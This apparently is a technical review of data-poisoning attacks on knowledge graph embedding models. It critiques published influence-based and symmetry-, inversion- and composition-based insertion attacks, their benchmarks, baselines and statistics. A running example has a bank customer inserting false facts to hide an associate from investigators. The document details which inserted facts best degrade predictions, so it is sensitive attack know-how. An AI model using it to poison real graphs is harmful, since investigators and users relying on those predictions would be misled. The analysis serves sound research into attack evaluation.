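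One reason is that the two experiments tested different things. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the order of a whole list of candidates, but an attacker who copies an influential fact needs only the top candidate. On WN18RR the list is short and the top candidate is often obvious. If the target's reverse is in the training data, the attacker will find it with either a rough score or an exact one. On a graph as dense as Nations, no single fact is likely to stand out so clearly.

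The substitution then obscures whatever advantage remains. Pezeshkpour and colleagues scored the facts they inserted, while Bhardwaj and colleagues scored other facts and inserted altered copies of them, so a better choice of original need not give a better copy. The substitution can't fully explain the lack of a clear advantage, however, because the influence function had no consistent advantage in deletion either, where the attacker makes no substitution.

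The two experiments also handled the Hessian differently. Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed it in full, while Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated its effect and added damping. Strong damping reduces the influence score to little more than a gradient dot product. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results for the two scores are nearly identical (0.90 and 0.90 for DistMult insertions, 0.89 and 0.89 for ComplEx, 0.91 and 0.92 for ConvE). That could mean that curvature doesn't matter on this graph, or that the damping removed most of its effect. Counting how often the two scores chose the same fact at several levels of damping would help distinguish these possibilities.

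Kinship gives another reason for caution about generalizing from Nations. The gradient dot product, which leaves out the Hessian, still had a correlation of 0.77 with retraining there, so the Hessian's importance varies between graphs of similar size. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attackers can do without the Hessian when they look for influential facts. Their experiments support this for finding a fact to delete or copy on WN18RR, but not for scoring candidate insertions directly, or for graphs like Nations, where leaving out the Hessian spoiled the ranking of both insertions and deletions.

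## How much of the measured damage is caused by the inserted fact?

On WN18RR, random insertions barely affected the three multiplicative models, so the small falls after inserting the chosen copies were probably due to those copies. The FB15k-237 results are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues lowered the MRR of DistMult's targets from 1.00 to 0.61 by inserting 100 facts chosen with the influence function, but inserting 100 random facts anywhere in the graph still lowered it to 0.66.

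The table gives the targets' MRR and Hits@1 on FB15k-237 after each kind of insertion. Both figures were 1.00 beforehand.

| Inserted fact | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fact anywhere | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
| Random neighbour | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| Direct attack | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.59 |
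| CRIAGE | 0.66 / 0.50 | – | error | – |
| Feature dot product | 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| Feature distance | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| Feature cosine | 0.63 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.74 / 0.61 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
| Gradient distance | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.60 |
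| Gradient cosine | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| Influence function | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.58 |

DistMult's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) fell by 0.39 after the best attack and by 0.34 after random insertions, so random insertions caused 87% as large a fall. For the other three models, the share was between 88% and 93%. Among the DistMult rankings that lost first place, MRR fell to about 0.29 in both cases.

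The random facts themselves can hardly explain so much damage, since they make up 0.04% of the training data. If their entities are spread evenly over the graph, only about 3 of the 100 targets share an entity with any of them. Deleting 100 random facts instead of adding them gave much the same result, with an MRR of 0.68 for DistMult, 0.65 for ComplEx, 0.63 for ConvE and 0.75 for TransE. All these experiments involved training the model a second time.

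### What the protocol compares

The experimenters take 100 targets that the victim model ranked first, insert one fact per target all at once, train a single new model and rank the targets again. Bhardwaj measures the attack's effectiveness by the difference between the two models, and keeps the settings fixed so that tuning can't affect the comparison.

However, retraining with the same settings and data doesn't produce the same model, because training starts from random vectors, goes through the facts in a random order and randomly drops parts of the vectors. The second model will therefore rank some facts differently. A target that starts in first place can only stay there or fall, so choosing such targets practically guarantees a lower average after retraining, whatever the attacker inserts. This is an inference from the design of the experiment, and it doesn't establish how large the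 effect is.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 rankings. In 1,200 of them, the right answer comes first every time the model is trained. In another 2,400, it comes first in half of the training runs, and in the remaining 6,400 it never does. Any one run has 2,400 correct first places, for a Hits@1 of 0.24. An experimenter takes those 2,400 as targets and retrains the model on the same data. The right answer stays first in the 1,200 reliable rankings, but in only 600 of the other 1,200. Hits@1 for the targets falls from 1.00 to 0.75 without any attack or any change in the model's overall accuracy.

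The selection on FB15k-237 was stricter than in this example. DistMult ranked only 1,183 of the 20,438 test facts (5.8%) first, even though 24% of its individual rankings had the right answer on top. This is probably because a target had to come first in both its subject ranking and its object ranking, so luck could affect its selection twice. On WN18RR the two figures are much closer, at 38% and 44%, and random edits anywhere in that graph did little harm to the multiplicative models.

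Retraining a model on the unedited graph would have measured the inserted fact's effect directly, but Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report doing this. The original model in their results is the victim itself, which scores 1.00 because they chose targets on which it did.

The poisoned models could also have provided a control with little extra computation. DistMult ranked 1,183 facts first, and the experiment used 100 of them as targets. The other 1,083 had passed the same selection but had no insertions aimed at them. Ranking them again with the poisoned models would have shown roughly how many facts lose first place through retraining alone.

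### How stable is a first place?

*Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) proposes measures of how much link predictions vary between random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. It describes earlier work in which models retrained with different seeds disagreed about individual facts even though their overall Hits@10 was nearly identical. In the invented example, half of the first places are also unreliable, and the average accuracy does not show it. Lawrence and colleagues' deletions on FB15k-237 also suggest instability, since removing one random adjacent fact often changed the model's top answer.

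There is also strong evidence that retraining need not lower MRR by a third. When Lonardi and colleagues tested CRIAGE's deletions against ComplEx on FB15k-237, 48 of the 50 targets stayed in first place after retraining, and the MRR across all 50 was 0.973. The published averages are consistent with the other two falling to second and seventh place. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests on the same graph, by contrast, random deletions lowered the MRR of ComplEx targets to 0.65.

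Lower accuracy can't be the reason, because the two ComplEx models were about equally accurate on the full test set, with an MRR of 0.31 for Lonardi and colleagues and 0.34 for Bhardwaj and colleagues. But Lonardi and colleagues define a prediction's rank by its object alone, which makes the selection less strict. They also changed the training settings they had borrowed from earlier work, because the loss on held-out facts rose during training even though MRR and Hits@1 still looked good. Either difference might make first-place rankings more stable.

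Retraining is therefore the most likely cause of most of the damage on FB15k-237, but its share is unknown. Something else in the original experiments could have lowered the ranks in every condition, and an unedited control would have shown that too.

### Is the remaining difference larger than chance?

Once the fall after random insertions is subtracted, the advantage of choosing a fact carefully is small enough that sampling error matters. For 100 independent targets and a Hits@1 near one half, the standard error is

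$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

Each target has two rankings, so the error could be as low as 0.035 if the two rankings varied independently. If two attacks were compared on separate sets of targets, the difference between them would have an error of 0.05 to 0.07. DistMult's Hits@1 was 0.45 after insertions chosen with the influence function and 0.52 after random insertions anywhere in the graph, a difference of 0.07.

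The attacks used the same targets, though, which can make the comparison more precise. For example, with one ranking per target, the chosen facts might dislodge 9 targets that the random facts don't, while the random facts dislodge 2 that the chosen facts don't. The difference is then 7 targets, with a standard error of about √11, or 3.3, so it is probably real. If the counts were instead 24 and 17, the difference would still be 7, but the standard error would be 6.4. The published averages are consistent with both cases.

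Sharing targets also doesn't remove the randomness of training, because each figure in the table comes from a single retrained model. The two random baselines suggest how large this noise is. For ComplEx, 57% of the rankings stayed in first place with a random neighbour added and 52% with a random fact from anywhere, although a false fact about one of the target's own entities should do at least as much harm. Reporting the best of seven influence scores exaggerates the attack's advantage, since the lowest of seven noisy results will look good even if all seven scores are equally effective.

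Looking only at the influence function avoids that last problem. On all four models, its insertions lowered MRR more than either random baseline did, by about 0.03 on average. If all three kinds of insertion were equally harmful and the models' results were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 81 tries. So the chosen facts probably do some damage on FB15k-237, but 0.03 is a better estimate of that damage than 0.39.

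### What happened in the 2025 re-run

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, use a language model to choose which facts to attack. They also ran an attack labelled as Bhardwaj and colleagues' influence function on the same two graphs, for comparison. On FB15k-237 its insertions did no better than random ones:

| MRR after insertion, FB15k-237 | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | Average |
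|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, 2021 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Random neighbour, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Influence function, 2025 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Random, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A much larger disagreement appears on WN18RR, where deletions chosen by the influence function lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.22 in 2021 but only to 0.86 in 2025. (Random deletions in 2025 also gave 0.86.)

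The 2021 paper drew each model's targets from the facts that model ranked first, whereas Li and colleagues say they used only facts that all four models ranked first, to reduce randomness. Such facts probably have more support in the graph, which would make them harder to dislodge. Requiring all four models to agree could also leave very few targets on WN18RR, where the TransE model in the 2021 paper ranked only 15 test facts first.

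But different targets should also affect the other attacks, and the direct attack's deletions left ConvE with an MRR of 0.71 in both papers. A more likely explanation is that the 2025 experiment used a different influence score. The table compares its WN18RR results with three of the original scores.

| MRR on WN18RR | Influence function, 2021 | Feature distance, 2021 | Feature cosine, 2021 | "Influence function", 2025 |
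|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, DistMult | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, ComplEx | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Deletion, ConvE | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Deletion, TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Insertion, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Insertion, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Insertion, ConvE | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Insertion, TransE | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

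The original scores for feature similarity and the influence function differ clearly only for ConvE and TransE. In all four of those rows, the 2025 figure is close to the feature-similarity score and far from the influence-function score. Li and colleagues' introduction also describes influence-based attacks as calculating the similarity between the embeddings of facts, which is what feature similarity does. The evidence that the 2025 attack used feature similarity is circumstantial, but anyone could check it because both papers have public code. If it did, the 2025 results reproduce the original feature-similarity attack on WN18RR quite well but don't test the influence function, and their failure on FB15k-237 counts only against feature similarity.

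The 2025 random insertions are hard to reconcile with the theory that MRR falls on FB15k-237 because the targets had been ranked first by luck. Li and colleagues chose targets that four different models all ranked first, which is unlikely to happen by luck, so their targets should have been much more stable. Yet random insertions still lowered MRR to between 0.66 and 0.74, about as far as in 2021. Either first-place rankings on this graph are fragile for some reason that all four models share, or the selection rule excluded fewer lucky rankings than intended. Li and colleagues report no unedited control either.

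### Interference and damage elsewhere

The experimenters insert all 100 facts before retraining, so they can't tell which insertion affected which target. Some entities in FB15k-237 appear in many facts, so an insertion aimed at one target can easily shift an entity in another. The copying attack may add to this, because an unusual entity that is the least similar to many others will receive several false facts. This interference could make the attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

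Karl has one target and inserts one fact, so he wouldn't get accidental help from facts inserted for 99 other targets. Reproducing his situation would require retraining the model separately for each target. At the 15 minutes per model that Lawrence and colleagues reported for FB15k-237, testing one attack on 100 targets would take 25 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible. Batches of ten targets would reduce this to two and a half hours, with much less interference than a batch of 100.

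The published results after poisoning also cover only the targets, so they don't show whether the rest of the bank's predictions stayed about as good as they were, which Karl needs. Measuring the poisoned model on the whole test set would show this, and also whether the second training run had produced a worse model overall, in which case the targets would have fallen along with everything else.

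### Density, benchmarks and neighbourhoods

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, insertion reduced DistMult's MRR by 39% on FB15k-237 and by 11% on WN18RR. They conclude that their attacks degrade predictions more on WN18RR, which is true of deletion but not of these insertion results. For insertion, only the advantage over a random neighbour is larger on WN18RR, at 0.10 compared with 0.04.

They attribute the difference to density, since a model of FB15k-237 probably learns each prediction from a group of neighbouring facts and a single edit changes little. They leave attacks on groups of facts to future work. Density could reasonably explain why chosen facts had a smaller advantage, but it doesn't explain why random edits were followed by a much larger fall on the denser graph. If anything, more evidence about an entity should make its vector more stable. Perhaps the FB15k-237 models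 score many other answers just below the right one, so that a slight change in the vectors is enough to reorder them.

Both graphs are also old (FB15k-237 dates from 2015 and WN18RR from 2017), but Li and colleagues still used them in 2025. Bhardwaj warns that they may not resemble the graphs used in safety-critical work, and that the outcome would very likely change with other loss functions and training methods. Bhardwaj also says in the thesis that some of FB15k-237's test facts make little sense, which makes it hard to judge whether an attack has found the right supporting fact.

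Another problem with comparing papers is that attackers in different studies may edit different facts. Bhardwaj notes that the direct attack's original experiments included only edits around the target's subject, while CRIAGE's included only edits around its object. The attribution experiments allow both. Their written definition of the neighbourhood covers facts with the same subject or the same object as the target, but their formula is broader and lets either entity appear in either position. For the target (Karl, works_with, Joe), the fact (Joe, works_with, Karl) is a neighbour under the formula but not under the written definition, since its subject and object both differ from the target's.

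That small difference could change the results a lot. On WN18RR, the most damaging deletions that Bhardwaj lists for ComplEx were the targets with subject and object swapped. An attack limited to facts that have the target's subject as their subject, or the target's object as their object, could not have removed them. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply one definition to all the attacks they compare, so their comparison is fairer than one between figures from separate papers.

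### Controls for a sound evaluation

Experimenters should first train several models on the clean graph with different seeds, and target only facts that all of them rank first. Another clean model, not used to select the targets, then shows how far the targets fall in rank without an attack. The experimenters should retrain several times in each of three conditions, with no insertions, random insertions or chosen insertions. Ten seeds per condition would mean training 30 models, which would take seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

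Splitting the targets would help separate the effects of an insertion from those of retraining. The experimenters could choose 200 targets and insert one false fact for each of a random 100. The other 100 would go through the same retraining, with the same false facts in the graph, but none chosen to target them. If predictions for both halves worsened equally, the insertions would have no targeted effect.

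The results should include each target's rank as well as the averages, since different averages can put the same attacks in a different order. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate this with two targets that both start at rank 2:

| New ranks | Total places lost | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.38 |

The second result is clearly more damaging than the third by MRR, although the targets lost two places in both. Lonardi and colleagues suggest also reporting the average change in rank, which treats every place equally but is sensitive to outliers. In their CRIAGE experiment, a single target accounted for most of the total change. A list of individual ranks avoids both problems and allows a paired comparison of targets, which the published averages do not.

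The random baseline should also match the attack more closely. If the copying attack does better than a random insertion, the reason could be its choice of an influential fact or its choice of a dissimilar replacement. A suitable control would take a random neighbour and make the same replacement, so that any remaining difference would measure what the influence score contributes.

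## Do facts that support a rival answer do more harm than facts chosen by influence?

The copying attack tries to lower the target's score. But an investigator reads a ranking, so Joe also loses his place if somebody else's score rises past his. In the relation-pattern attack by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the attacker picks a decoy fact, such as (Karl, works_with, Alice), and adds facts that should raise its score. There was already a hint that this might work better, since the CRIAGE variant that raised a rival's score had done more damage than the one that lowered the target's.

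Filtered ranking still rules out inserting the decoy itself. This isn't only a quirk of the tests. A bank looking for Karl's unrecorded associates would also leave out anyone already on record as one. The inserted facts therefore have to support the decoy indirectly, through one of three patterns that embedding models can learn. Bhardwaj's thesis illustrates them with Karl:

| Pattern | Rule | Facts inserted to raise (Karl, works_with, Alice) |
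|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | $(x,r,y)\Rightarrow(y,r,x)$ | (Alice, works_with, Karl) |
| Inversion | $(x,r_i,y)\Rightarrow(y,r,x)$ | (Alice, has_employee, Karl) |
| Composition | $(x,r_1,z)\wedge(z,r_2,y)\Rightarrow(x,r,y)$ | (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice) |

The decoy is the conclusion of the rule, and the attacker inserts the premises. The attacker does the same for the ranking of subjects, using a second decoy with somebody else in Karl's place.

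### Why symmetry works

DistMult gives (o′, r, s) and (s, r, o′) the same score, so training on (Alice, works_with, Karl) raises its score and that of (Karl, works_with, Alice) by exactly the same amount. The filter doesn't catch the reversed statement, so against DistMult the symmetry attack has the same effect as inserting the decoy itself.

Suppose one training step moves the vectors of Karl and Alice by half the gradient of the inserted fact's score and leaves works_with unchanged. Karl goes from (1, 2) to (1.25, 2.5) and Alice from (0.5, 2) to (1, 2.5). Alice's score as Karl's colleague rises from 2.5 to 4.38. Joe's score rises only from 3 to 3.75, so he drops to second place. An influence score computed from Joe's score alone would count this insertion as helpful to him, while one computed from the softmax loss would count it as harmful.

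The explanation fits the other models less well. ComplEx tends to score a fact and its reverse alike only for relations that really are symmetric. ConvE's formula isn't symmetric, but its training may have led it to treat a fact and its reverse alike. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on both subject–relation and object–relation pairs without separate vectors for reversed relations, which would have had this effect if both kinds of pair went through the same network.

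For TransE, the symmetry rule holds only if the relation's vector is close to zero. The inserted fact pulls Karl toward Alice plus works_with, but the decoy fits perfectly only if Karl plus works_with equals Alice. If the inserted fact fits perfectly, the decoy misses by twice the length of the relation's vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain the damage to TransE by the change in Karl's position, which also disturbs the target's score. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the decoy contributes little to the damage in TransE.

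### Choosing the relation, the decoy and the connecting entity

The attack makes up to three smaller choices instead of searching through millions of facts. It chooses only a decoy for symmetry, a decoy and a relation for inversion, and a decoy, a pair of relations and an entity to connect them for composition.

To find relations, Bhardwaj and colleagues treat each relation as an operation that turns the subject's vector into the object's. In a multiplicative model, the subject's vector times the relation's should roughly equal the object's. Applying a relation and then its inverse should return the original vector, so the two relation vectors should multiply to 1 in every position. Two relations compose into a third if the product of their vectors is close to the third relation's vector. TransE uses sums instead of products, so the vectors of inverse relations should add up to zero. FB15k-237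 has 56,169 pairs of relations to try for composition, which is manageable because the attacker computes them once for all targets.

This picture fits DistMult badly. DistMult ignores the order of the two entities in a fact, so if a graph contains both hypernym and its inverse hyponym, training will tend to give them nearly the same vector. Multiplying a vector by itself entry by entry gives all 1s only if every entry is 1 or −1. The published selection rule is also a problem because it requires a dot product close to 1. In 200 dimensions, two relations that multiplied to 1 in every position would have a dot product of 200, so the rule would not select them.

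For the decoy, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three methods. The soft truth score turns each fact's score into a probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, and measures how far a rule holds for particular entities. With $a$ as the probability of the premise and $b$ as that of the decoy,

$$\phi(a\Rightarrow b)=1-a+ab$$

The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest value, where the premise looks likely and the conclusion doesn't. In DistMult, a symmetric pair has $a=b$, so the expression becomes $1-p+p^2$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$. Against DistMult, choosing by this fuzzy-logic value therefore means choosing the candidate the model is least sure about.

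The second method takes the candidate ranked just below the target, on the theory that the model can be tipped more easily between two close scores. The third takes the entity with the lowest cosine to the one it would replace. The methods can disagree completely, as they do for the choice of a rival to Joe:

| Candidate | Score with (Karl, works_with, ?) | Soft truth | Cosine with Joe | Method that picks it |
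|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | rank |
| Acc_joe | 1.75 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – |
| Country_K | 0 | 0.75 | −0.32 | soft truth |
| Acc_clean | −0.5 | 0.76 | −0.60 | cosine |

Only the rank method produces a human colleague for Karl.

The cosine method pushes Joe down the ranking here, although it looks like the worst of the three because its chosen account starts so far behind him. Bhardwaj and colleagues justify the method by saying that an entity unlike Joe probably doesn't occur near Karl, but DistMult's scoring provides a better reason. Training on (Acc_clean, works_with, Karl) moves Karl's vector toward the product of works_with and the account. The account's vector points largely away from Joe's, so Joe's score drops. A step of the same size as before takes Joe from 3 to 2.06. The account only reaches 0.81, but Alice, whom nobody was trying to promote, overtakes him with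 2.38. The cosine method is therefore partly an influence attack, because it tends to select an insertion whose gradient opposes the target's.

For composition, the attacker also has to choose the entity that connects the two inserted facts. To keep the search for a decoy manageable, the soft truth version first sorts the possible connecting entities into between 50 and 300 clusters. Bhardwaj and colleagues pick the entity with the highest soft truth score, because it "satisfies the composition pattern for the decoy". But the decoy and its probability $b$ are already fixed by this stage. Since a rule with a false premise counts as true in logic, the score $1-a(1-b)$ is then highest when $a$ is lowest, so the procedure selects the connection that the model scores as least plausible.

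Some of the resulting facts are implausible. To weaken the prediction that the actress Mila Kunis is female, one composition attack on ComplEx added that she performed in a film called Autism and that Autism has its headquarters in a city called Male. Implausible facts change the vectors more during training, so they may not be a bad choice, but the stated reasoning doesn't support choosing them.

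### What the attacks did

Bhardwaj and colleagues targeted every test fact that the clean model ranked in the top ten. They inserted the poisoning facts for all the targets at once, then retrained the model. The table gives the targets' MRR. For inversion and composition, it shows the lowest MRR from the three decoy methods.

| Inserted facts | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
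|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Random neighbours | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Direct attack | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| CRIAGE | 0.87 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.54 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Symmetry, soft truth | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Symmetry, rank | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
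| Symmetry, cosine | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Inversion, best | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Composition, best | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On WN18RR, insertions based on symmetry do far more damage to the three multiplicative models than anything else. With the best decoy method for each model, MRR falls from 0.90 to 0.57 for DistMult, from 0.89 to 0.56 for ComplEx and from 0.92 to 0.61 for ConvE. The paper gives the ComplEx fall as 33%, which the thesis corrects to 37%. Random insertions account for at most 0.05 of each fall. Each model has over 1,200 targets, so the choice of targets can't explain a gap that size either.

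Most displaced targets stayed near the top. ConvE's Hits@1 fell from 0.89 to 0.28, but the rankings below first place had an MRR of about 0.46, so most of them must have been second. This is expected, because one decoy can push a target down only one place. If a decoy had overtaken every DistMult target and nothing else had changed, DistMult's MRR would have fallen to about 0.46.

A few targets fell much further. With cosine decoys, the ComplEx target linking the verb "scratch" to the noun "scabies" dropped by 40,554 places, nearly the whole graph. A decoy that outranks the target lowers it by only one place, so the insertions must have moved the target's own vectors a long way. The decoys came from the verb "itch" and the noun "itching", so words with opposing vectors can still be related. This is possible because, in a multiplicative model, a relation with negative entries gives linked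 entities opposite signs in those positions.

Bhardwaj also reports that the target that moved most under the soft truth version of the symmetry attack on WN18RR had 11 neighbouring facts, while the one that moved least had 146. This is consistent with sparse evidence making a prediction vulnerable, though two targets are too few to establish this.

On FB15k-237 the attack is weaker, and the retraining problem returns. DistMult's MRR fell from 0.61 to 0.46 after the symmetry attack and to 0.54 after random insertions, so nearly half of the fall occurs even when the facts are chosen at random. Using whichever decoy method did best for each model, the advantage over random neighbours is 0.08 for DistMult, 0.03 for ComplEx, 0.05 for ConvE and 0.07 for TransE. To two decimal places, the earlier direct attack ties with the decoy attacks on ComplEx here and on TransE in WN18RR, although Bhardwaj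 and colleagues write that their attacks outperform earlier ones in all cases.

Inversion did little on either graph, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that this was because both benchmarks had lost their inverse relations. With no true inverse to find, the attack chose unrelated relations, such as the languages of a television programme as the inverse of a web page's category, and inserted the claim that Official Website has the language Jay-Z. They repeated the test on WN18, which still has its inverses. There, inversion was the strongest attack on ComplEx, lowering MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, compared with 0.89 for symmetry. On DistMult, it lowered MRR only from 0.82 to 0.79.

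They conclude that DistMult is more sensitive to symmetry. But if DistMult had learned nearly the same vector for hypernym and hyponym, inserting a hyponym fact should have worked about as well as the symmetry attack, which reached 0.50. The rule for choosing the inverse may have picked the wrong relation.

Karl's original scheme, in which he pays money into Alice's account, is a composition attack, the version that works worst. On WN18RR, it damaged the multiplicative models only 0.01 to 0.02 more than random neighbours did, and on FB15k-237 it did no more damage than random neighbours to any model.

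### Why some attacks helped TransE's targets

On WN18RR, composition raised the MRR of TransE's targets from 0.36 to at least 0.53, an increase of 49%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys had risen too. They suggest that TransE suits composition so well that adding the pattern to a graph that lacked it improved predictions in general. This makes some sense, because if one relation's vector in TransE is the sum of two others, following the two inserted facts leads exactly to the decoy.

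The explanation doesn't cover the symmetry attack with soft truth decoys, which raised MRR to 0.57 without adding any composition. And on WN18, two of the three composition attacks lowered TransE's MRR.

TransE's trouble with symmetric relations may offer a better explanation. If s + r must be close to o and o + r must be close to s, r has to be nearly zero. The closest answer to (s, r, ?) is then s itself, which the filter doesn't remove unless the graph contains (s, r, s). The correct answer can rank no higher than second, which would explain why only 3% of these targets' rankings started in first place although all the targets were in the top ten. Thousands of false facts might lengthen the relation's vector enough that s is no longer the closest answer. The share of first-place rankings did rise, to between 27% and 36% in the four attacks that helped the targets. Counting how often s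 outranks the target before and after poisoning would be an easy way to check this conjecture.

### Comparing the two attacks

It is tempting to put symmetry's fall of 0.33 on DistMult beside the copying attack's 0.11 on the same graph and declare a winner. The experiments differ in too many ways for that:

| | Pattern-based insertion | Influence-guided copying |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | every test fact ranked in the top ten | up to 100 test facts ranked first |
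| DistMult targets on WN18RR | 1,315 | 100 |
| Facts inserted per target | 2, or 4 for composition | 1 |
| Share of WN18RR's training data added | about 3%, or 6% for composition | about 0.1% |
| Training loss | binary cross-entropy | softmax |
| DistMult's MRR on the targets before the attack | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The clean models weren't equally good either. ComplEx had an MRR of 0.24 on the whole FB15k-237 test set in the pattern experiments and 0.34 in the attribution experiments. The baselines also differed, because the pattern experiments extended the direct attack and CRIAGE to insert facts around both of the target's entities.

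Bhardwaj and colleagues' attribution paper left a detailed comparison for later. Bhardwaj's thesis contains one, for ComplEx only. It uses the same models and targets as the pattern experiment and allows two insertions per target, so the copying attack took the two most influential facts and altered each one. The table also includes results for random neighbours and the direct attack from the same set-up.

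| Inserted facts | WN18RR: MRR / Hits@1 | FB15k-237: MRR / Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
| Random neighbours | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Direct attack | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Copies, feature dot product | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.42 |
| Copies, feature distance | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Copies, feature cosine | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.41 |
| Copies, gradient dot product | 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
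| Copies, gradient distance | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Copies, gradient cosine | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.41 |
| Symmetry, best | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.38 |

On WN18RR, even symmetry's weakest decoy method, at 0.62, did much more damage than the best copies. On FB15k-237, the two approaches differed little. Symmetry's three versions ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the copies, which did no more damage than random neighbours.

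Bhardwaj says symmetry does better because ComplEx is sensitive to the pattern and because the symmetry attack aims at the target's rank, while the copying attack aims at its score. On WN18RR, though, the two attacks may often insert the same fact. If the most influential fact is the target reversed, (o, r, s), the copying attack can replace s with the least similar entity s′ and insert (o, r, s′). The symmetry attack with cosine decoys inserts the same fact to attack the ranking of subjects. It then inserts (o′, r, s) to attack the ranking of objects, whereas the copying attack moves on to the next most influential fact, which may be a poor choice.

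The figures are compatible with this. The cosine version of symmetry lowered ComplEx's MRR by 0.27. Half that drop would leave an MRR of 0.755, and the gradient-guided copies left it at 0.75 or 0.76. The match could be a coincidence, and comparing the two lists of inserted facts would settle it.

Symmetry is also much faster. Finding the insertions for all the DistMult targets took about 3 seconds on WN18RR and 10 on FB15k-237. Gradient similarity took 40 to 52 seconds on WN18RR and over half an hour on FB15k-237, though that is only about half a second per target.

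The comparison leaves out the full influence function, as well as DistMult, ConvE and TransE, and later work doesn't seem to have covered them. Li and colleagues omitted the pattern attack from their 2025 tests because it can only insert facts, and they gave priority to attacks that can both delete and insert. They did include an attack based on learned rules that needs no access to the model. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a 2024 survey, presents the attribution attack as an extension of the pattern attack, which makes their designs sound more alike than they are.

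No one has tested influence scores fairly on this task either, because the thesis also inserts the altered copies without scoring them first. Bhardwaj suggests that an attack aimed at both the score and the rank of the target could be stronger than an attack aimed at only one. Influence scores could be used for this with a small change. The attacker would replace the gradient of Joe's loss with the gradient of the gap between Joe's score and Alice's, then insert the fact predicted to narrow that gap most. The fact chosen by symmetry, (Alice, works_with, Karl), would be one of 3.4 million candidates on Karl's side of the graph, and the attacker would find out whether it was the best one.

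## What can an attacker do without access to the model?

Influence scores are computed from a trained model. Feature similarity requires the model's learned vectors and scoring formula. Gradient similarity also requires its training loss, and the influence function requires all of these plus the other training facts, which are used to estimate the Hessian. The copying attack also uses the vectors to choose a replacement entity. Karl has none of these, but an outsider may be able to read the graph, and several attacks published since 2022 require little else.

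Researchers call these attacks black-box because the attacker can't see the model, but the attacker can still read every training fact. This assumption is realistic for Wikidata, a public graph that anyone can download and edit. It is less realistic for Karl, who knows about his own deposits but not those of the bank's other customers.

### Mining rules

In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt look for the target's main support with logical rules. They use AnyBURL, a program that, as *SAFRAN* (2021) explains, samples random walks through the graph and generalises them into rules. Suppose the graph records that Karl works with Dana and that he pays money into an account she owns. A walk through those facts could yield the rule

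$$(X,\text{deposits},Z)\wedge(Z,\text{owned\_by},Y)\Rightarrow(X,\text{works\_with},Y)$$

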